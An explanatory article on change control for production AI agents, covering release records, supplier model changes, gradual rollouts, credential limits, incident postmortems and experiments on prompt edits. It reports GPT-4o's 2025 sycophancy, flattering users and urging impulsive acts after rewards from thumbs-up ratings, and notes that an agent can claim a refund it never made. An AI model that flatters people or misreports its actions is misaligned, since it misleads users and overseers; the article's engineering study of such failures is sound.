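# Change control for production AI agents: versions, tool permissions, credentials and audit logs

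## What a production AI agent consists of and what change control covers

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database query, a payment function or a program that sends email. The model runs in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and choosing again until the task ends. A production agent does this on live systems, with real customer records and real money. Rewording its instructions, moving it to a newer model or giving it a password with more access can change what it does, even if the program code stays the same.

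Change control is the set of procedures an organisation uses to decide which changes go live, test them beforehand and undo them if they turn out badly. Software engineers developed these procedures long before there were agents. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* that an agent should be treated as a software system that needs the same continuing maintenance as other software. Their review of 355 papers found many controlled evaluations but less evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation, so public accounts of incidents fill much of the gap.

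### A refund agent

The example here is a fictional online shop whose agent answers customers, reads their orders, issues refunds and sends email. The model it uses and the suppliers' terms are real.

A customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived broken. The harness, which is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and manages its memory, puts this message after the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. The model requests a call to the tool `read_order`. The harness runs the query, using a credential (a secret key that the order database accepts as proof of permission), and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests the returns policy, then a $38 refund, then an email to the customer. Each time, the model only produces text that names a tool and the values to pass to it, and the harness runs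 the tool. A limit in the harness or at the payment company therefore applies whatever text the model produces, while a limit in the system prompt works only if the model follows it.

An agent release is the exact set of model version, prompt, settings, tool definitions and permissions that an organisation deploys together. The shop's record of its current release also lists the harness and the documents the agent can look up, because changing either can alter the agent's answers.

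**Refund agent, release 14, 1 December 2026**

| Part | Version in this release | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `claude-opus-5-5` | The shop's engineers, by choosing another; Anthropic, by changing how it runs the model or by retiring it |
| Settings | Settings file v3: effort medium, at most 10 turns | Engineers; Anthropic, through new defaults |
| System prompt | `support-prompt` v31 | Engineers, and support managers with editing rights |
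| Tool definitions | `read_order` v4, `issue_refund` v6, `send_email` v2 | Engineers; the payment and email companies behind the tools |
| Retrieved documents | Returns policy, copy of 24 November 2026 | Legal and customer-service staff |
| Harness | `refund-harness` 2.8.1 | Engineers, or the supplier if the shop rents its harness |
| Credentials | Orders key v5 (read only); refunds key v9 (up to $100 each, expires 31 December); mail key v3 | Security administrators |

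An engineer could easily overlook the documents the agent relies on. If a lawyer shortens the returns period from 30 days to 14, the agent will start refusing refunds it would have approved the day before, even though the prompt and the program haven't changed.

Commercial services now keep records of this kind. Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the documentation for a service that hosts agents, shows a sample record that puts the model, its effort setting (roughly, how much work the model puts into an answer), the system prompt and the tools under one version number. The number goes up by one with each change. If an engineer changes the model without specifying the effort setting, the service also resets effort to the new model's default. Customers can override the model, prompt or tools for a single session without creating a new version, so the version number alone is not enough to establish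 what ran. The record also has no field for the harness, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says "evolves alongside the model".

Other products cover less. In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, Quessadda-Vial (2026) compared five platforms for running and monitoring language-model applications. All five kept versions of prompts, but none offered a fixed, agreed record of the whole configuration. She chose the comparison's categories and proposes her own model to fill that gap, so the comparison may favor her model. Even so, the refund agent's engineers would need such a record when something breaks.

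### What the supplier can change

The shop pays to use a provider's model, and a careful customer starts by specifying an exact version. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised that models with a date in their name do not change. It advised against using "-latest" names in production, since these switch to each new model when it comes out. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new models under the similar name `chat-latest` in June, August and October 2026.

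An agent's behaviour can change even when the exact name of its model does not. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a fault in how they encoded images. The fix changed the models' behaviour on images under the same names, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. On 30 October, OpenAI changed a default in the harness it runs for customers. It now condenses long conversations in the background, which may raise the number of tokens (the units of text for which customers pay).

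OpenAI announced both of these changes. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn of a worse case, in which a supplier changes a model without notice and the customer finds out weeks later from falling satisfaction scores. They illustrate it with a hypothetical travel assistant and don't measure how often it happens. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model's identifier, logging it with every decision and replaying a set of recorded cases at every update. These precautions take little effort, so they make sense even if unannounced changes are rare.

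Suppliers also withdraw models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*, and it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 61 days after announcing the retirement. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns, but as little as two weeks for previews. Requests to a retired model fail, so if release 9 of the refund agent ran on Sonnet 4.5, the shop can no longer return to it. Suppliers remove settings too. Anthropic removed `temperature`, which controls how random a model's output is, from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026.

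### Change control for ordinary software

Change control starts from an agreed state. *Baseline configuration*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes this state as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and can change only through change control procedures. Each change then goes through a fixed series of steps. Suppose a programmer at the shop wants to correct how its website calculates delivery charges.

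The programmer proposes the change by writing it in a separate copy of the code and giving a reason for it. A colleague compares the new code with the old and approves or rejects the change. NIST's rule for this step, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires the reviewer to consider security and privacy, and the organisation to keep a record of the decision. Automated tests then check that the new code does what the programmer intended and that everything else still works. Behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it is called a regression.

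Tests miss things, so careful teams use a gradual rollout: they give the new release a small share of traffic first and widen it if measurements hold steady. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a faulty version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, making the overall error rate 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. The release runs at limited scale for a fixed time, called the soak period, while engineers compare it with the old version running alongside it. Comparing it with the old version's results from the day before would be weaker, because customers may have behaved differently that day. If the new version does worse, the team returns to the earlier release, which is called a rollback.

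All this is worth the time because, in Google's experience, new program versions and configuration changes trigger most incidents.

### What differs for an agent

The same steps broadly suit the refund agent, but its test results are less certain. The delivery calculation returns the same charge for the same parcel every time, whereas an agent may handle a complaint correctly once and wrongly the next time. Engineers test agents with evals, which are repeatable test sets with a scoring rule, run against an agent release. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches an eval in which a customer wants a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. The scoring program also checks that the refund went through, since an agent can announce a refund it never made.

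Anthropic advises running each test case several times. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³). The same variation makes it harder to compare two releases, because it can produce negative flips, which are cases that the old version passed and the new version fails. If an agent passes each of 200 cases 98% of the time and the eval is run twice on the same release, an average of about four cases (200 × 0.98 × 0.02) will pass the first time and fail the second. But chance would almost never make a case with a 98% success rate drop from ten passes in ten attempts to four in ten.

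The refund agent's instructions are in ordinary English, but editing them changes what the agent does, much as editing code would. A programmer who deletes half a line of code usually gets an error message, but a manager who deletes "pass any claim over $100 to a colleague" from the instructions does not. AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management* describes a hypothetical helpdesk agent in which a prompt update accidentally drops the instruction to escalate unresolved problems, and nobody notices the lost requests until users complain. An edit that fixes one behaviour can also break another. Engineers can look for such effects by ablation, which means removing one component, such as one line of a prompt, to measure its effect. When a team wants to change both the model and the prompt, Badagi and colleagues advise testing the new model with the old prompt first, then changing the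 prompt separately, so that a fall in the score has one possible cause.

Who reviews a prompt edit depends on where the prompt is stored. PromptLayer's *Manage, version, and monitor OpenAI prompts* advertises a service in which non-technical staff edit prompts and move them into production without a software release, so they can fix bad wording quickly. OpenAI's *Prompting* instead advises developers to "treat prompts as application code", in files that go through the same review, tests and release steps as the program. In line with this advice, OpenAI has deprecated its own hosted prompts and scheduled their shutdown for 30 November 2026. Either arrangement can include review and testing, but only the second puts prompt edits through the program's own checks by default.

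The third difference is that a rollback cannot undo what an agent has already done. Restoring the shop's old delivery calculation gives the next customer the right charge, but restoring release 13 of the refund agent does not recover the money that release 14 paid out or remove its emails from customers' inboxes. Even a 5% rollout tests the new version on real accounts. AWS recommends first running the new version in shadow mode, where it receives live traffic but cannot affect users. For the refund agent, the harness would have to record each refund request instead of carrying it out, and give the model a made-up reply from the payment company. This trial is safer than a live one but less realistic, because the model's later steps would depend on that reply.

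Long-running agents also complicate releases, because an update can arrive when they are halfway through a task. According to Ge and colleagues, Anthropic handled this in its Research feature, which sends several agents to search in parallel, by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually shifting traffic to the new one.

### Two questions for the cases

The incidents and experiments of 2025 and 2026 concern two problems: how to stop a change from making an agent worse, and how to limit the harm when the agent errs anyway. Review, evals, gradual rollout and rollback address the first. The second requires controls that work even when a release has passed every test, because an agent that handles refunds correctly 98% of the time will still get some wrong.

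One such control is a tool allowlist, a list of the only tools or actions the agent may use. The refund agent's list has three entries. If a customer's message leads the model to generate a call to `delete_order`, the harness blocks it because that tool is not on the list.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Engineers apply it largely through credentials. An access token is a credential that a program presents with each request, and the token scope is the set of resources and actions that the token permits. The shop's orders key can read orders but not alter them, and its refunds key expires at the end of the month. Suppliers have begun to support such limits for their own keys. Since 10 September 2026, OpenAI has let customers set expiry dates on new project keys and administrators enforce a maximum lifetime.

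The blast radius is the most that one faulty change or action can affect before someone stops it. The shop can calculate it for release 14. Suppose the agent handles 400 conversations an hour, the harness allows one refund in each, the refunds key caps each refund at $100, and the staff need two hours to notice a fault. The worst case is 400 × 2 × $100, or $80,000. At a 5% rollout it is $4,000. Without the cap on the key, neither figure would have an upper limit, even if the shop reworded the system prompt.

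After an error, the shop has to find out who was affected. A data-touch audit log records what data an agent read, changed or sent, when, and on whose authority. To explain an agent's answer, Badagi and colleagues would keep different records: the versions of the model and prompt, the retrieved documents and the latest eval scores. Those would help the shop work out why the agent emailed one customer's address to another, but the shop needs the data-touch log to learn how many other customers' addresses the agent had read that week, and under which key.

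## Claude Code in March and April 2026: three changes that lowered quality

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. It reads and edits files on the user's computer, runs commands and tests, and can make dozens of tool calls for one request. In March 2026 users began to complain that it had become less intelligent, and some later found it forgetful and repetitive. On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), a postmortem (an engineering team's account of a failure). It traced the complaints to three changes Anthropic had made: one to a setting, one to the harness and one to the system prompt.

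The models did not change, so customers who called them directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. The faults did affect the Claude Agent SDK, which customers use to build their own agents. If the online shop had built its refund agent with the SDK, the agent could have got worse without anyone at the shop changing it.

### What each change was for and what it broke

In February, Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code with the default effort set to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that it used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. On 4 March, the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product. After complaints, Anthropic added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but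 most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, the company reversed the decision.

The change to the harness concerned long conversations. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. To avoid reprocessing it all each time, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy in a cache, but they delete the copy after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after a long break therefore waits while the servers reprocess everything, and uses more of their allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a single message sent after an hour's pause in a 900,000-token conversation can use up a significant share of the user's limit.

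On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make resuming idle sessions cheaper. After a session had been idle for an hour, the harness was supposed to remove the model's older reasoning from the conversation once, then keep all new reasoning. Because of a bug, it kept removing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. For example, an agent might have worked out before the break that it must leave a function alone because another program relied on it. After the break, the conversation would still contain the agent's edits and tool calls, but not its reason for leaving the function alone. Affected agents kept working, but they repeated themselves and made odd choices of tool.

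The removals also altered the conversation from one request to the next, so the cached copy no longer matched. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast. If so, the change wasted tokens, although it was meant to save them. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

The prompt edit came with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. This helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the launch, engineers added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. They tested it for several weeks, found no regressions in the evals they ran, and released it with the model on 16 April. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

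### How the changes got through

Anthropic's evals had detected a slight loss of intelligence from the effort cut, but the company judged the extra speed to be worth it. Many users disagreed. Evals can measure such a loss, but a company needs evidence about users to learn how they weigh it against speed.

The clearing bug went undetected in human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. In a blog post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones, and he had 11 of them open as he wrote. If many customers work as he does, tests that always start from a fresh session miss much of the product's normal use.

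Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from engineers. One was an internal-only test of how the servers queue messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Some staff also used a different build, which Anthropic uses to try out new features. The team took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

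Anthropic had tested the length limit on too narrow a set of evals. During the investigation, it ran more ablations with a broader set, and one eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not name the eval or say how many cases it contains, and a drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance unless the eval is large. Running many comparisons also makes it more likely that one of them will show a drop by chance. But chance is a weaker explanation when two models show the same drop, and removing one line took very little work, so the decision to remove it was reasonable even on this evidence.

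Users' complaints might have revealed what the tests had missed, but they were inconsistent because the changes affected different users at different times. The effort cut affected people who kept the default setting, and the clearing bug affected people who took long breaks. Between 26 March and 7 April, some users had both problems, some had one and some had neither. Anthropic had fixed both by 10 April, but the length limit caused a new problem on 16 April. The company had been investigating reports since early March. At first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evals nor its staff could reproduce the problems.

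InfoQ reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from studying code first towards editing it straight away. This is good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, but it can't show which change was responsible, because several things had changed in the same weeks.

### Separating overlapping changes

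A gradual rollout with a comparison group can show the effect of each change. Take Anthropic's effort cut and clearing bug, with invented figures. Suppose a coding agent has a million sessions a week, and users undo its edits in 10% of them. Cutting effort to medium raises that rate by 2 percentage points. The clearing bug raises it by 15 points, but only in the fifth of sessions that have been idle for an hour, so the overall rise is 0.2 × 15, or 3 points.

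If the company releases both changes to everyone, the rate rises from 10% to 15% over a few weeks. New customers also arrive in those weeks, and existing ones take on harder projects, so the engineers can't tell how much of the increase each change caused.

In a gradual rollout, the engineers first choose what to measure and how large a rise will stop the release, say one point. They do this before seeing any results, so that nobody can move the limit to save a favourite feature. The harness then makes a random draw for each user and puts 5% of users on medium effort. A separate draw puts 5% of users on the new clearing code. Everyone stays in the same group throughout, so nobody's agent changes halfway through a task. The two draws produce four groups:

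| Group | Share of sessions | Sessions in which users undo edits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 90.25% | 10% |
| Medium effort only | 4.75% | 12% |
| New clearing code only | 4.75% | 13% |
| Both changes | 0.25% | 15% |

To measure the effect of medium effort, the engineers compare all users who have it with all users who do not. The rates are 12.15% and 10.15%, so medium effort adds 2 points. One user in twenty in each group also has the clearing bug, which adds 0.15 points to both rates and cancels out. An influx of beginners would also cancel out. The same comparison for the clearing bug gives 13.10% and 10.10%, a difference of 3 points.

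Both changes exceed the limit, so neither rollout goes beyond 5%. The engineers then split the sessions by type to look for the cause. In sessions that have been idle for an hour, users undo edits about 25% of the time with the new clearing code and about 10% without it. Other sessions show no difference, so the engineers know to look at the code that handles idle sessions.

They should also check the small group with both changes. If the two effects add up, its rate will be 15%. A rate of 20% would mean that each change makes the other worse, which testing each change alone could not show. This group has 2,500 sessions a week, which is enough to tell 15% from 20%.

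The soak period has to be long enough for a fault to appear. A release that went from 5% of users to all of them in 50 minutes would have reached everyone before any session on it had been idle for an hour. The period also has to be long enough for chance to even out, which depends on traffic. With 50,000 sessions in a group, chance typically moves a 10% rate by at most about 0.3 points either way, so a rise of 2 points stands out. The refund agent has 400 conversations an hour, so a 5% rollout would cover only 480 a day, and chance could move the same rate by almost 3 points. The shop would have to wait a week or so, or give the release to more customers and accept that a fault would affect more of them.

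Without randomly assigned groups, engineers have to work backwards from complaints to find the cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. The team built statistical models relating hourly user retention to the AI model, software version, hardware, time of day and customer's plan. Such models can identify possible causes but can't confirm them, because customers on different plans may differ in many other ways. The team therefore also ran evals on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and took those machines out of service.

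### What Anthropic's remedies would have caught

Anthropic promised several new controls, some of which it had already tried on the original faults during its investigation. It tried code review and ablation with broader evals, and the ablation exposed the length limit. Most verdicts in this table, however, are judgements based on how each fault arose.

| Remedy | Effort cut | Clearing bug | Length limit |
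|---|---|---|---|
| Broad evals on each model for every prompt change | No | No | Yes |
| Ablation of each prompt line | No | No | Yes |
| Soak period and gradual rollout | Probably | Probably | Possibly |
| More staff on the public build | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Code review with access to more repositories | No | Probably | No |

Running broad evals on every prompt change would have caught the length limit if they had included the eval whose score later dropped. Testing each model separately matters because the limit also reached people using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although engineers had written it to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. Anthropic has since told its engineers to restrict changes meant for one model to that model. The effort cut and the clearing bug were not prompt edits, so a rule for testing prompt changes would not have applied to them.

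An ablation can show which line lowered quality, but testing each line of a 100-line prompt on 20 evals with three models requires 6,000 comparisons. If one comparison in a hundred gives a false alarm by chance, engineers will have about 60 false alarms to investigate. The method can also miss a harmful line. If two lines both demand short answers and either is enough to lower the score, removing only one changes nothing, so it makes sense to also test removing related lines together.

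Soak periods and gradual rollout can catch the widest range of problems, because they depend on what happens to real users and not on what engineers thought to test. They would probably have exposed both the effort cut and the clearing bug. They are less likely to have exposed the effect of the length limit, since a 3% drop on one eval may correspond to a smaller change in what users notice. The rule also has a gap, because Anthropic will apply these controls to any change that "could trade off against intelligence", and an engineer has to recognise that risk first. The effort cut plainly qualified, but the clearing change was supposed to save time and money, and an engineer could easily have treated it as routine maintenance.

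Putting more staff on the public build exposes them to the same faults as customers, provided they also leave any experiments that run only inside the company. This might not have revealed the clearing bug, because the change to how Claude Code displays reasoning also hid it in most sessions of the public version. OpenAI went further in its Codex investigation. According to Tibo, it moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on or off), which reduces the number of combinations that can hide a fault.

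To test the improved code review on the clearing bug, Anthropic gave its automated reviewer the faulty code again, along with the other repositories needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but shows little about everyday use, because the test covered only one bug and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

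Such promises call for some caution. Anthropic's earlier *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about August and September 2025, described three overlapping faults that looked like random degradation. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but its evals did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company promised more sensitive evals and continuous tests on live systems. Seven months later, its evals again failed to reproduce the problems at first. The causes were different, so the earlier measures may have worked against the faults they were designed for, but they did not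 protect Claude Code from changes to its prompt and harness.

Customers also wanted to hear about problems sooner. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident, and that a detailed explanation weeks later is no substitute. Anthropic has opened an account on X to explain its product decisions. This may help people who use Claude Code interactively and can see when its answers get worse, but it does less for a company that runs an agent unattended. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ wrote that in automated pipelines a drop in quality goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". A company with unattended agents needs to run its own evals on a schedule, even when it has changed nothing itself.

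### GPT-4o in April 2025: good metrics, bad release

A year earlier, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, with evals, expert testers and a trial with a comparison group, but still withdrew it within days of release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

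The problem came from training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably pushed the model further toward agreement. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

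Before the launch, the evals generally looked good, and an A/B test in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no eval for sycophancy, although the company's researchers were studying related behaviour. OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against a few testers' misgivings, and it decided to launch on the basis of the results.

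The A/B test compared the right groups, but its results depended partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the company had just trained the model partly to earn. A model can do well on such a test because it flatters people. A slower rollout judged by the same ratings would only have spread the update more slowly. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, users complained about real faults that the company's evals had failed to reproduce. User feedback is valuable evidence of whether people are satisfied, but a safe release also needs measures that do not improve when the agent tells people what they want to hear. The refund agent's customer ratings, for example, would probably rise if it approved every claim.

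OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company made a quick edit to the system prompt to reduce the flattery, without changing the model itself. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also added sycophancy evals to the release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. The first promise is the hardest to keep, because testers may have vague misgivings about many releases, including good ones. OpenAI does not report how often that happens, but if it is common, letting misgivings block a launch will delay many sound updates. A practical compromise is for the company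 to have testers write down examples of what feels wrong and turn those into an eval before deciding whether to launch. If the testers' examples had included flattery, OpenAI could have measured it in both versions before the launch.

### Later postmortems

Some faults are much easier to detect than worse answers, which trigger no alert unless somebody has already decided what to measure. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI's services had an outage of about two and a quarter hours, during which Codex wrongly rejected requests and some users could not log in to ChatGPT. OpenAI's write-up (2026) concerns error rates and delays, which software can measure. By November, OpenAI was using agents to investigate slowdowns in ChatGPT, from the first alert to recovery.

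OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, six days after Anthropic's postmortem, describes a closer parallel to the Claude Code case. It investigates why OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No eval score had fallen. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

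OpenAI found the source by comparing groups of traffic. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Users had picked the personality themselves, so the comparison could not prove that it was the cause. OpenAI therefore used its training records to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Mentions also rose during training when the Nerdy instructions were absent, so the habit was spreading beyond the personality OpenAI had rewarded for it.

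OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, and employees who tested that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. The company added a line to Codex's instructions to suppress them and published a command that removes the line for users who want the goblins.

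## Experiments on prompt edits and model updates: why a fix breaks something else

Most edits to a production agent's prompt are small and have one purpose, like OpenAI's line about goblins. Someone notices a fault, rewrites a sentence and checks that the fault has gone. In 2026, several groups of researchers measured what else such edits change and found that a repair often breaks cases that used to work, sometimes while the overall score rises.

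### Why text for one function affects another

Changing one section of a prompt can affect behaviour that another section covers, whereas in an ordinary program an engineer can rewrite the function that formats emails and leave the one that calculates refunds alone. Suppose the refund agent's system prompt has an "Emails" section, which includes the line "be generous and apologise for the trouble", and a separate "Refunds" section. The harness sends both to the model as one text, and through a mechanism called attention, any earlier token can influence each new token the model produces. Models learn in training that a heading usually marks a change of subject, so the agent will probably apply the line mainly to its emails, but nothing in the model's design stops the line from making it more generous with refunds too.

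*Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) looked for this effect in career-ops, an open-source agent that scores job advertisements against a candidate's CV. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent scored 12 advertisements three times each with the original prompt, then did the same with each of three edited versions, for 144 runs in all. The edits should not have changed the score being tracked, which rates how well the CV fits the job from 1 to 5 and averaged 2.72 with the original prompt.

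| Edit | Average change in score | 95% interval | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a 200-line module for judging recipes | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 | −0.11 |
| Added "Professional Chef" to the list of job types | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 | 0.63 |
| Changed headings, emoji markers and section order, but not the meaning | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 | −0.29 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across the 12 advertisements. Only the chef edit produced an interval that excludes zero. It raised the scores of 8 of the 12 jobs, although none of them was related to cooking. The shift was too small to change any of the agent's recommendations.

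The chef edit is more closely related to the score than it sounds. The agent uses the list of job types to classify each job, and Lin and Liu chose this score because it depends on that list more directly than the others do. It is still surprising that an entry matching none of the jobs changed the score at all. The experiment doesn't show that format changes are harmless, because the interval for the format edit allows for a fall of 0.25, which is larger than the chef edit's rise. With only twelve advertisements, one agent and one model, the experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is.

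A shift of 0.17 matters most near a cut-off. If the refund agent rated each claim from 1 to 5 and paid those that scored 3 or more, the same shift would lead it to pay some claims that used to score just under 3. An eval that checks only the final decision would miss the shift unless it included such a claim, so it makes sense to compare the scores too.

Lin and Liu recommend rerunning the tests for all modules after an edit to any one of them. They surveyed four open-source agents, including career-ops and OpenClaw, and found no automated tests of behaviour in any. Testing every combination of modules quickly becomes impossible. OpenClaw has more than 10,000 user-written skills, which makes about 50 million pairs. Even a small set of combinations can require many evaluations. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests 27 combinations of instructions about format, persona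 and urgency on 164 programming problems with five models, which takes 22,140 evaluations.

### What happens when an editor repairs one failure

The chef entry was an arbitrary edit, but most real edits respond to a failure. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) tested whether such repairs are worth making. The agent, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions and got 143 right. Its short instructions told it to think briefly, end with a line that starts "Answer:", and give the letter of the option in multiple-choice questions. The same model then acted as editor. It saw one of the 37 failures, picked at random, along with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. It was told to keep them general and not to mention the question. This produced 27 usable revisions, and the agent answered all 180 questions again with each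 one.

Fourteen of the 27 revisions fixed the failure the editor had seen. But the average revision fixed about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers, so the score fell by 19 points. Only four revisions scored higher than the original. An engineer who retested only the failed question would have approved 14 revisions, at least ten of which did not improve the agent.

More than half of the broken answers failed on form because they hit the length limit before reaching an answer, gave it in the wrong format or left out the answer line. A sentence in the original instructions limited the agent's reasoning to under 150 words and specified how to write the last line. Revisions that kept this sentence lost 4.9 points on average, and those that rewrote it lost 26 points. The editor decided whether to keep the sentence, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. When Rong He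 allowed longer answers and accepted other formats, the average loss shrank to 9.8 points.

In a second experiment, the harness supplied the sentence about length and format, and the editor could not change it. Revising the sound instructions now lowered scores by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The two experiments also used different questions and divided the instructions differently, so protecting the sentence may not fully explain the smaller drop, but it takes little work. The shop could also protect anything else that another program has to read, such as the format of a refund request, by keeping it in files that support managers cannot edit.

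Repairs worked better when many failures had one cause. Rong He planted faulty rules in the agent's instructions, such as one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and these rules cut the agent's score to 53%. Revisions of these instructions repaired about 21 failures and broke about 11 correct answers. Of the 28 revisions, 21 raised the score. This suggests that engineers should collect several failures and look for a common cause before they edit the instructions.

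The editor sometimes failed to find the cause. Another planted rule told the agent to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the answer key had "5". The editor saw 12 failures of this kind and never removed the rule's effect. It attributed six of them to the agent not following the rule, although the agent had followed it, and two of the revisions stated the rule more firmly.

The second experiment tested whether confining an edit to one section of the prompt breaks fewer correct answers than rewriting the whole prompt. Single-section edits broke 0.6 percentage points fewer with Qwen, but 2.4 points more with Phi-4-mini, another small model. The difference for Qwen is too small to rely on, since changing only the blank spaces in its instructions moved its score by between −0.4 and +1.7 points.

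A third agent answered questions about a shop's orders by writing short programs. For this agent, the single-module edits broke 4.5 points more than the complete rewrites did, partly because they changed more. More than half of the rewrites reproduced the agent exactly, so they could not break anything. The single-module edits also had the advantage of targeting the part known to be at fault, and they raised accuracy by 11.2 points, against 4.4 for the rewrites. On this evidence, a short edit in one place needs the same tests as a long one.

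Testing each revision before accepting it helped some agents. Rong He let the editor try up to three times and kept the first revision that scored no lower than the original on a separate set of questions. For Phi, this cut the share of correct answers that became wrong from 14.0% to 9.6% for complete rewrites, and from 15.0% to 7.9% for edits to a module that the editor picked. The screening rejects some of the worst revisions but does not help the editor write better ones. The final scores came from a third set of questions, because a revision that does well on one set may have done so by chance.

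A stronger model would probably write better revisions than these small models did. But Rong He found a similar balance between repairs and breakages in the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code with the help of larger models. A typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The agent still scored 50%, because it tested its new versions and built mostly on the good ones. In a simulation where edits did no good on average, the same selection method produced a median score of 51%. Selection may therefore explain the whole gain, though some edits may still have been well aimed.

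### Slices: where a better release is worse

An overall score combines the cases a change fixed with the cases it broke, so it cannot show which kinds of task got worse. Engineers can find out by dividing the test set into slices, or groups of similar cases, and scoring each one separately. The refund agent's slices might include damaged goods, late parcels and claims over $100.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) examined four changes to mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software. Two of the changes were prompt edits taken from the history of the agent's code. The test set contained 500 real problems from open-source projects.

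| Change | Success before | Success after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: tool calls replace commands written as text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
| Prompt: new wording on when and how to submit a solution | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
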